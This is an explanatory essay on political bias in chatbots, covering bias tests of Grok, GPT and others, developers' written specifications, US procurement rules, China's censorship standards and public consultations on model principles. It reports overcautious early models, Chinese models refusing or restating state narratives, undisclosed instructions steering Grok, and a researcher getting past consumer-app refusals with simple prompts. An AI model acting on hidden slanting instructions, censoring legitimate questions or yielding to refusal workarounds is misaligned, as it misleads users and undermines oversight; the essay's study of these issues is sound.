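In June 2026, The Washington Post put political questions to six models through their APIs and sorted the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Even Arya, which the right-wing network Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its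 answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that the Post limited answers to 30 words. That leaves little room for two arguments, although Gemini usually managed to fit them in. An answer labelled left-leaning isn't necessarily wrong, since on some of the topics the right-leaning position conflicts with the scientific consensus.

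On trans rights, Grok gave only the right-leaning side, which matches Musk's public position. The Decoder suggests that someone intervened on that subject. The events of 2025 make this plausible, but one matching answer doesn't prove it.

Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, got a very different result in October 2026. It asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 congressional and governors' races in the midterm elections. Convovo named only the race in its prompt, required a single candidate and prohibited hedging. It asked about each race three times through the API, and both models could search the web.

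GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time, and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. The counts in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026), show that both percentages exclude refusals and candidates from outside the two main parties.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Chose the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other answers | 13 | 24 |
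| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

GPT chose Democrats in 75% of all its answers, and Grok chose Republicans in 66% of its answers. The politics of each district don't explain this difference. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), which summarises a report by the technology site TechCrunch.

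GPT tended to search for the candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT relied on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in 23%.

Parikh therefore tested the models on 30 races without web search, this time giving them the candidates' names. GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined five times. Grok declined 27 times and chose three Democrats. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights and that Grok's comes from its searches.

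The evidence is better for GPT than for Grok. When Convovo extended this test to all 479 races, Grok refused all three times in 441 of them, so the test could not show whether it had a preference in those races. The test also changed two things at once, by turning off search and by supplying the names and parties. Even if Grok's searches do produce its Republican choices, its training or an instruction could be making it search for crime and immigration. Every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens of text that the researchers had not written and could not read. This text might contain political instructions, or only directions for using the search tool.

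OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is objective by default and that testing the API with a prompt demanding a recommendation does not reflect what ChatGPT's users see. Both companies' consumer apps did refuse the same question, but Parikh later got around the refusals with simple prompts and received mostly similar recommendations. OpenAI's reply is a fair objection to the claim that ChatGPT routinely tells people to vote Democratic, but it doesn't cover businesses that build their own products on the API. Parikh also worries about less direct questions, such as which election issues matter most, where a model could show the same preference without naming a candidate. Only 8% of Americans say they use chatbots for election information, according to a Pew survey that TechCrunch cites.

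The two 2026 tests used different versions of Grok and different questions, so they don't show that it moved suddenly to the right between June and October. A model can argue for left-leaning policies from memory and still recommend Republicans after reading conservative voter guides.

Anthropic has acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias, so a developer that wants to correct its model's slant also chooses how to test whether it has succeeded. Anthropic's own test gave models pairs of prompts, one from a left-leaning and one from a right-leaning point of view, and graded how evenly they responded. Grok 4 scored 96%, two Claude models 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*. A model could do well on this test by helping both sides equally and still favour one of them when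 asked for its own view.

### Written specifications

Musk promised to fix Grok in a post on X. OpenAI and Anthropic have a more formal process, built around their published specifications.

OpenAI says that staff from many departments write and approve changes to its Model Spec, usually in response to public feedback, problems that staff find during development, new company policies, or new products and abilities. Under the Spec, models should be objective by default on contested questions and willing to explore any topic from any perspective, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). Users and businesses can override that default only with an explicit instruction.

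These rules allow GPT-6.1 Sol to name a candidate when a user insists on one. But Convovo's prompt did not specify a Democrat, and the model chose one 97% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with objectivity as the default.

OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. This would rule out an instruction like the one Grok had in February 2025 to ignore criticism of Musk. The promise does not cover products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, and outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps it only if they can see the system messages.

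Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude names its authors. The main one is Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, and Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. It says Claude should treat people across the political spectrum fairly, give balanced information and, by default, not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. This restraint applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

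That is close to the distinction between an error and a perspective. A constitution can require a model to state clear evidence plainly, but the developer still has to make the hardest decision, which is what evidence counts as clear. Musk thought the evidence on political violence was clear, and so did many of the people who thought Grok had been right.

Outsiders can see much more of documents like OpenAI's Model Spec than of most other decisions about a model. OpenAI publishes versions of the Spec on GitHub, where anyone can compare them line by line. It no longer writes a blog post about every update, so readers may have to look for changes themselves. The Spec does not include every internal policy or describe the training in full. Someone who finds a new sentence about objectivity can see what OpenAI wants, but not which examples it used to train the model or who at the company objected.

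A careful specification doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. GPT-5.5 gave the most one-sided answers in the Post's test, more than a year after OpenAI published its commitment to objectivity. The 30-word limit may have exaggerated the slant, but Gemini's answers were less one-sided under the same limit.

### Should the developer decide?

The best argument for leaving these decisions to developers is speed. xAI removed the old instructions after 16 hours, and a slower process involving outsiders would have left Grok posting praise of Hitler for longer. But xAI's haste seems to have caused much of the trouble. A single employee caused the "white genocide" replies, and a review before release might have caught the problem with the July update.

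Developers are also easier to hold responsible than a committee would be. When Grok praised Hitler, it was clear which company was responsible, and xAI apologised and explained what had happened. Users got the February change reversed by making it public. Public pressure works best when the output is shocking and visible. A gradual shift in answers about taxes attracts much less attention, and the public learned how far Grok had shifted only because the Times reran the old prompts.

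Users who dislike one model's answers can switch to another. Someone who wants both sides of an argument can use Gemini, and Musk built Grok for people who dislike the politics of other chatbots. Developers also respond to each other. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised the model's political lean as "comparable to Grok", according to The New Republic. Meta may have been thinking of customers or of the government, which soon afterwards barred federal agencies from buying models that fail its test of ideological neutrality. But comparing models isn't always easy. Convovo found a split through the API that ordinary users couldn't see, because the consumer apps refused to answer.

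Musk decided that Grok's original answer about political violence was wrong, and he controlled the company that could change it, so anyone who thought the answer was right had nobody to appeal to. OpenAI's process involves many more people, which makes one person's opinion less likely to prevail, but those who decide all work for OpenAI, even when the company has consulted the public.

Publishing prompts has made xAI's changes easier to follow, but some remain hard to explain. The published prompt did not contain the old instructions that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts, or anything that told Grok 4 to look up Musk's opinions. More than a year after xAI promised openness, Convovo's researchers could not read the extra text in their own requests to Grok. SpaceXAI, as the company is now called, could publish that text without using any computing power for training.

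All of this matters more because so many people use the same model. Readers can compare a newspaper's articles from before and after its owner changes the editorial line, but a chatbot's answers are mostly private, and each user sees only their own. Patrick Murphy, a technology executive and former Biden appointee, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a tool like Grok could sway public opinion or help mobilise voters. None of these tests measured whether Grok changed anyone's mind.

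The case for developer control is strongest when an answer is plainly false or dangerous, because a quick fix helps nearly everyone. It is much weaker for the questions about government and the economy on which Grok's answers moved to the right in July 2025. Those questions were not urgent, and xAI could have announced the changes in advance and published before-and-after answers while keeping the final decision.

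## What can governments make developers change?

xAI changed Grok's political answers without asking anyone outside the company. A government can overrule a developer, and the United States and China do this in different ways. The US government sets conditions for the models it buys, while the Chinese government sets conditions for any model that companies offer to the public in mainland China.

### The United States as a buyer

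On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality (White House, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025). Under the first, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

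The two principles correspond roughly to errors and perspectives. But the order also lists ideas that it treats as ideology under the heading of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), including unconscious bias and systemic racism, both of which researchers study. A model that summarised their work accurately would satisfy the first principle, but an official could still object to it under the second.

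The government argues that it should hesitate to regulate private models but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. One of its examples is an image generator, apparently Google's Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers. Those images were wrong, and any large customer can refuse to buy a product that makes such mistakes. But in February 2024, more than a year before the order, Google had stopped Gemini from generating images of people, within days of public criticism.

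In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, issued instructions requiring agencies to ask every vendor for a document describing the model, an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, and a way for users to complain about outputs that break the principles. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, content filters, the vendor's own bias test results, and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) advises agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights where possible.

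Most of these requirements concern disclosure. The order lets vendors disclose ideological judgments by publishing a system prompt, for example, so a developer could in principle sell the government a politically slanted model if it disclosed the slant. An undisclosed instruction, like the one that made Grok ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump in February 2025, would be a much clearer violation.

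Each agency judges whether the models it buys comply, and must give its staff a way to report outputs that don't. If a vendor refuses to correct a problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the system. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for barely checking existing contracts. Agencies have to add the new terms to existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The guidance exempts national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

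### The contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts through which many agencies buy software, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause that became weaker with each draft. Under the March version, a model could not refuse a government request because of the vendor's policies, but the vendor did not have to retrain it or alter its weights, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). The June version dropped a related duty to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes", as the privacy group EPIC (2026) noted, but kept the two principles.

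The final clause took effect on 19 October. Its main requirement, quoted in Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, is that a vendor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to put accuracy and objectivity first. The clause drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments, but the government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem.

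A vendor must also tell the government within seven days about a change that materially increases bias or makes a model less truthful. If the government ends an order because of a violation, the vendor pays for removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. For a large developer, losing future government sales would probably matter more than this cost.

The Pentagon followed on 20 October with a memo to its purchasing officials. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three of the memo's templates: a form for choosing what a vendor must disclose, wording for the request to vendors, and wording for the contract. Compliance with the White House's principles is mandatory, but officials can adjust the templates to the risk of each purchase, so two military offices could set different requirements for the same model.

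### Can a vendor comply?

The software industry objected that nobody could meet the standard exactly. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, told GSA in July that the words "nonpartisan" and "neutral" were too unclear to turn into technical measures. A language model's outputs are also probabilistic, so a vendor can't guarantee that every answer will be accurate or that no user will ever draw out a partisan one. The alliance also saw a contradiction in the June draft, which told vendors to reduce bias while its neutrality principle seemed to forbid filtering outputs.

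Many vendors don't make the model they sell. A company that builds a document tool on someone else's model can rewrite its system prompt, but it can't retrain the model or force the developer to do so. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) raises this problem on behalf of companies that sell to the government.

The June draft also let the government keep its test methods secret unless it took action against a vendor. The alliance asked for published benchmarks and for a duty to make only "commercially reasonable efforts". GSA adopted something close to the second request. Published benchmarks matter more for correction, because a developer that fails a secret test learns that an official dislikes its answers but not which ones to change.

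The final clause did not settle the argument about vagueness. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says ideological content could mean "very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause leaves less opportunity for political misuse, but that an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, had predicted the original order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

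These opposing criticisms both have some merit. The duty is weak enough that a vendor with good documents can probably satisfy it without changing its model. But an official who can suspend a model at any time doesn't need to prove that the vendor broke a rule. There seems to be no public evidence yet that a developer has retrained a model because of the order, or that an agency has ended a contract over it.

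In a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance said that the makers of nearly every major model hold secular and progressive views and build them into its answers (webindia123, *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views*, 2026). *Vance warns of political bias in AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that he also described political bias in models as a threat to free speech.

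Vance has some evidence for the slant, since several tests have found that most models lean left. There is much less evidence that developers intended it, and the order's neutrality principle covers only judgments that developers encode intentionally. A slant that came from web text, or from training a model to be helpful, would not violate that principle. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, objects that Vance's complaint seems to spare Musk, the one owner whose interventions are on public record.

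### China as a regulator

China's rules apply whether or not the government is the customer. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. According to the summary in *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), content must reflect "socialist core values" and must not incite people to overturn the socialist system, threaten national unity or harm the nation's image.

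The measures also require a company whose model breaks them to stop the output, remove it, correct the problem through steps such as further training, and report to the authorities (Article 14). If the company refuses to correct the problem, or the case is serious, the regulator can suspend the service. No US document in this area contains a general duty to retrain.

Like GSA, the Chinese regulators retreated from a standard nobody could meet. Their April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, and gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final measures require effective steps to improve accuracy and set no deadline for retraining.

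A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator, and in practice companies do this before release. In February 2024, a national standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which specifies how a company should test its model. It has since become the basis of a national standard. The 2024 version sets these minimums:

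| Test | Size of question bank | Passing result on a sample |
|---|---|---|
| General questions covering 31 risks | At least 2,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

Each of the two refusal tests uses a sample of at least 300 questions. With 300 in each, a model may answer at most 15 questions it should refuse, and refuse at most 15 it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question. The model has to learn which questions to refuse and how to answer the rest acceptably.

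The regulator seems to expect more than the published minimum. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 news report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts the model must decline. About half of these prompts concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Both ranges start at ten times the published minimum. A large firm can easily run that many questions, but writing them and training a model to pass takes skilled staff, which a small developer may lack.

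The government also supplies training material. The *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" that companies can use as safe text. Chinese authorities also blocked the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face in 2023. Companies therefore face pressure at every stage, from the pretraining text to the filter on finished answers.

### What Chinese models refuse and restate

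The filter is sometimes visible. *Financial Times* journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping, then saw a refusal replace it. Ball and Hackemann infer that software outside the model detected a forbidden word or idea, and note similar reports about DeepSeek. In such cases, the model can still produce the criticism, and the company only removes it from users' screens.

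Other refusals come from the model itself. In a study of 145 questions about Chinese politics, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu found that models from China refused significantly more often than models from elsewhere, and gave shorter and less accurate answers when they did reply. The model's origin made more difference than whether the question was in Chinese or English, which suggests that the gap doesn't come only from the Chinese text that developers everywhere train on.

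Models can also restate the government's position without refusing to answer. Ball and Hackemann cite several audits in which DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot avoided subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and repeated party positions on Taiwan and relations with the United States. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The center belongs to a rival government and chose which narratives to count, so the ratio depends partly on its judgment. But Waight and colleagues' academic tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest a similar tendency.

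None of these audits can show how much of the behaviour the rules caused. A Chinese company might avoid criticising the party even without a formal test, and its Chinese staff and pretraining text could also influence the model's answers. The refusals are easier to connect to the rules than the favourable answers are, because regulators require a set of prompts that the model must decline.

### Which steps each government controls

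| Step | United States, as a buyer | China, as a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Agency staff and government tests | Tests by the company, official review and users' complaints |
| Reporting | Staff complain to the vendor; the vendor reports material changes | The company reports illegal content to the authorities |
| Deciding | Each agency, for its own contracts | The regulator, for every public service |
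| Making the change | The developer, or the vendor through its settings | The company, including by further training |
| Checking | Agencies, often using the vendor's own evaluations | The company's required tests, then official review |
| Penalty | Suspension, loss of the contract and removal costs | Suspension of the service |

Developers make the change in both China and the United States, so neither government needs its own training capacity to correct a model. The Chinese government has much more control over whether the change is made, because a company that refuses can't offer its model to the public there. An American developer that disagrees with an agency can give up the contract and keep its other customers.

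Neither set of rules formally covers users elsewhere. China's measures cover only services available to the public in mainland China. The US order applies only to federal purchases, although when Trump signed it he encouraged "all American companies" to follow it, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

If a vendor retrains the model behind all its products, other users' answers change too, but they don't if it only edits the system prompt of its government product. Maintaining a separate government product is expensive, so vendors have a reason to keep one version. The Business Software Alliance warned GSA against requirements that would force vendors to maintain a separate one.

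Chinese rules affect users in other countries in the same way. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a company in Brazil that downloads them gets whatever refusals DeepSeek trained into the model, but not the filter in DeepSeek's own app. Outsiders have retrained some Chinese models to remove such refusals, but most people who download a model don't try to. Chinese state media can also affect foreign models through their training data, without any rule that applies to those models.

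Ball and Hackemann suggest that a global developer may apply the strictest country's rules to everyone, because a separate version for each region costs more. They don't measure how often this happens, but the software industry's own comments make it plausible. The Business Software Alliance objected to a rule requiring vendors to disclose changes made for foreign governments. It explained that developers generally design a product to comply with many countries' laws at once, so they can't easily say which feature serves which law. Gemini 3 Pro's refusal to write a protest flyer about Cambodia's king may be an example of a developer applying the strictest country's rules everywhere.

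This makes OMB's optional question about foreign rules useful. An American agency can ask a vendor whether another government's demands have changed a model's answers. Few other customers have the bargaining power to get a reply. But the public learns the answer only if the agency or the vendor publishes it.

### Do alignment methods help censors?

Alignment is the work of making a model behave as people intend. In a paper presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, Ball and Hackemann argue that its methods work as well for censorship as for safety. A developer can use the same training to make a model refuse to give bomb-making instructions or to answer questions about a massacre. Whoever chooses the training examples, raters or written principles decides what the model refuses.

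They call a restriction misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge it. They keep the definition narrow because countries disagree about the limits of free speech. China's refusal prompts are an example of the first, and Musk's changes to Grok are, in their view, an example of the second.

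They discuss the objection that a censor doesn't need alignment research. A government can ban a foreign model, as China has done, and a company can delete documents that contain forbidden words. Several of their examples involve keyword lists and filters, which are much older than chatbots. They also don't measure whether censorship became more effective after researchers published a particular method.

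The Chinese standard is better evidence for their argument than most of these examples. A keyword filter could easily refuse 95% of the forbidden questions, but it would also block many harmless questions about Chinese history and exceed the 5% limit. To pass both tests, a company needs a model that can tell a forbidden question from a permitted one on the same subject. Alignment researchers work on this problem when they try to stop models from refusing harmless medical or chemical questions, so their progress probably helps a censor.

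Ball and Hackemann only partly accept another reply, that courts and laws prevent misuse in liberal democracies. They think the US constitution would probably stop the government from ordering developers to censor, but might protect a private owner who slants a model. The purchasing rules lie somewhere between these cases, because a developer remains legally free to keep its model's answers but an official can make that choice expensive.

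People who take the risk more seriously might want alignment research to stop. They can point to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Someone in a repressive country can use a jailbreak much as they would use a virtual private network to get around blocks on websites, and every improvement in a model's resistance to jailbreaks makes this harder. Ball and Hackemann oppose stopping the research because the same improvements stop people from using models to plan violence, and because models that act with less supervision will need reliable restrictions even more.

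A halt would also do little for users in China. Companies there already have methods good enough to pass the regulator's tests, and they could keep developing them on their own. Ball and Hackemann instead want more disclosure, more competition between models, and public tests for censorship that cover many countries. Competition helps only people who can use another model, which excludes most users in mainland China. Outsiders can run the tests without a developer's cooperation, as the audits of DeepSeek show, but the developer doesn't have to change anything if its model fails.

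## What has asking the public changed?

In most of the cases so far, a developer or a government decided how a model should change. Anthropic and OpenAI have also tried asking the public. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. It later added one principle from the exercise to Claude's constitution. In 2025, OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank chatbot answers, then revised some passages of its Model Spec. Both companies kept the final decision about their products.

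### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains Claude partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Anthropic uses these choices as training data. The principles are in ordinary language, so people without technical training can write them. In 2023, Claude's principles still came from Anthropic's employees, who had drawn on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, to find out what the public would write instead.

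Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company for *Collective Constitutional AI*. They aimed to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the company's tools did not track. They included only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. In earlier trials without this filter, many people submitted statements that were off topic or made no sense.

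The participants were probably more interested in AI than the average American. The researchers assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but far more people have heard of a product than have talked about it in the past month.

Participants used Polis, an open-source website on which large groups vote on short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add statements of their own for others to vote on. The organisers supplied 21 examples to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants then contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The researchers give an average of 34, which is the number of votes per statement.)

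The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic, and only 275 remained. It removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements, along with ideas that a constitution could not put into effect, such as having the AI report illegal activity. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's post about the experiment, the moderators also rejected a proposal to keep people with a criminal record from using AI. A company could adopt such a rule, but it would govern who can use the product rather than how the model answers.

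### How votes became principles

Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus":

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Multiplying the shares prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. Suppose group A has four times as many members as group B, and 95% of A and 60% of B support a statement. Then 88% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.57. Another statement, with 86% support in each group, scores 0.74.

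The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cutoff score at 0.723. They chose 95 because they weren't sure the training would work with a constitution of a very different length, so the number of public ideas they included depended on a document the company had already written.

Most statements were not controversial. On the median statement, the gap between "agree" and "disagree" votes was 75 percentage points. But a score that rewards consensus also removes the subjects on which people disagree. Some participants wanted AI to put the common good before individual rights, and others wanted it to put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither statement made it into the constitution. The method can therefore find principles that most people share, but it doesn't settle disagreements.

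Even shared principles can conflict. Nearly everyone may want a chatbot to be honest and kind without agreeing on what it should tell someone who has written a bad poem. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and gave every principle the same weight.

The researchers also merged similar statements and rewrote each one as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Merging kept popular ideas from being counted several times, but Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better.

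About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, with principles on providing balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation, and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused more on preventing bad behaviour.

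### How the two models compared

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own constitution. Everything else was the same, including the pretraining data and the number of training steps, so any difference between the models should come from the constitutions. Both models were small, the size of Claude Instant, which kept the cost down.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
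|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows are Elo scores, which show how often raters prefer one model to another. The gap of 22 points is small. On the usual scale, it means that raters would choose the model trained on Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call the gap only just statistically significant, whereas Anthropic's post reports no significant difference. Huang and colleagues' table also labels the scores "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but their text treats a higher score as better.

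The clearest difference was in social bias. On a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, including age, religion and disability. Anthropic calls the difference clear but small.

On the OpinionQA survey questions, both models' answers were more like those of liberals than those of conservatives. But the public model, trained on principles that Americans chose, gave answers that matched every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the other model's did. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. This may be what the participants wanted, since they had asked for an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared their politics.

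The public model seemed more likely to give a definite answer to questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the evidence shows the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The participants' emphasis on objectivity may explain this difference. However, two of the researchers wrote the prompt as part of a set meant to bring out differences, so the example doesn't show how often the models differed in ordinary use.

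None of these tests directly measured whether a model followed its constitution. Both models also trained on the same prompts, some of which had little to do with the public's principles. Anthropic says this was probably a mistake, and that it noticed too late to fix it. Prompts that better matched the public's principles might have made the models differ more.

A thousand volunteers could write and choose principles in a web browser, but training a model on those principles also took Anthropic's staff and computing power. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for their previous responses. The team fixed this by giving harmlessness less weight in training. Anthropic doubts that the team could have trained the models without working closely with the people who had invented the method.

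### What reached Claude

Anthropic did not release the public model. But by the time it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it had added one principle from the exercise to Claude's constitution. Under this principle, the model should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were unchanged from the version it published in May 2023, according to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*.

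That document credits the new principle with reducing stereotype bias. The experiment can't confirm this, because it replaced the whole constitution at once and couldn't isolate one principle's effect. Still, the public had a documented influence on a released product, which most consultations of this kind can't show. That influence is very small compared with the 95 ideas participants selected by vote.

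There seems to be no public record of a second vote, even for the much longer constitution of January 2026.

### OpenAI's survey

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten teams grants of $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, but said the results would not be binding for the time being. It then ran its own pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which it says informed some of the changes in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec.

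The larger exercise followed in August. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India and Japan. About a third lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. Participants had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language. The English requirement left out people who use chatbots only in other languages, who often get less accurate answers.

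OpenAI showed participants prompts on sensitive subjects, each with four possible answers, instead of asking them to read the Spec, which is long and technical. It had generated three of the answers to reflect different views of how a model should respond, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model. Participants ranked the four answers and explained why. They also scored criteria that OpenAI had written for judging the answers, and wrote some of their own. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts.

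This approach avoids a weakness of Anthropic's. People who agree that a chatbot should be unbiased may disagree once they see two actual answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that showing examples of model behaviour would have improved their own process. But OpenAI's participants could react only to the situations and answers it had prepared, whereas anyone on Polis could bring up a new subject.

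### What 80% agreement means

To compare people's choices with the Spec, OpenAI gave the Spec's text to one of its reasoning models, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers accordingly. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was especially high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were most common on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

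The 80% agreement is less impressive than it may sound. Ranking four answers means choosing the better answer in each of six pairs, and if agreement is counted by pair, random guessing would match people's choices half the time. An average can also hide frequent disagreement among a minority in one country if most people agree with the Spec on nearly everything.

More importantly, the figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI points out that the text leaves a lot open to interpretation, so another model could rank the answers differently. OpenAI had also trained the ranker on human preference data, so the ranker may have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people tend to like, regardless of the Spec. OpenAI could have tested this by giving the ranker a different specification, or none, and checking how far agreement fell.

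### Which changes OpenAI accepted

OpenAI looked for possible changes where participants and the ranker disagreed most. In one approach, a model read the rankings and explanations, proposed new wording and tested whether it made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. For one conversation, participants wanted attention paid to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The researcher noticed this and the automated method missed it, although a researcher couldn't read the responses of a million people.

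OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, separating clarifications, which fit the Spec's existing principles, from changes to the principles themselves. It says it is less likely to adopt changes to higher-ranking rules, especially those that users and businesses can't override.

One accepted change concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI services, gives the wording before and after. The Spec already allowed general persuasive political content that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new version keeps this principle but clarifies that "general" refers to the audience. For example, a model may write a speech for a particular politician if the speech is for a broad public.

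OpenAI rejected or postponed two other ideas that had considerable support. Many participants wanted the model to produce political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI decided against this because someone might use it to target individuals on a large scale. Many also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI already intended to allow this eventually, but it postponed the change until it had better safeguards.

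OpenAI changed the Spec on 12 September 2025, about two weeks after the study appeared. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI credits public input for several improvements to the sections on limits and truth-seeking. Most of the other changes announced that day came from something else. For example, new rules for agents that act on a user's behalf followed the release of ChatGPT Agent.

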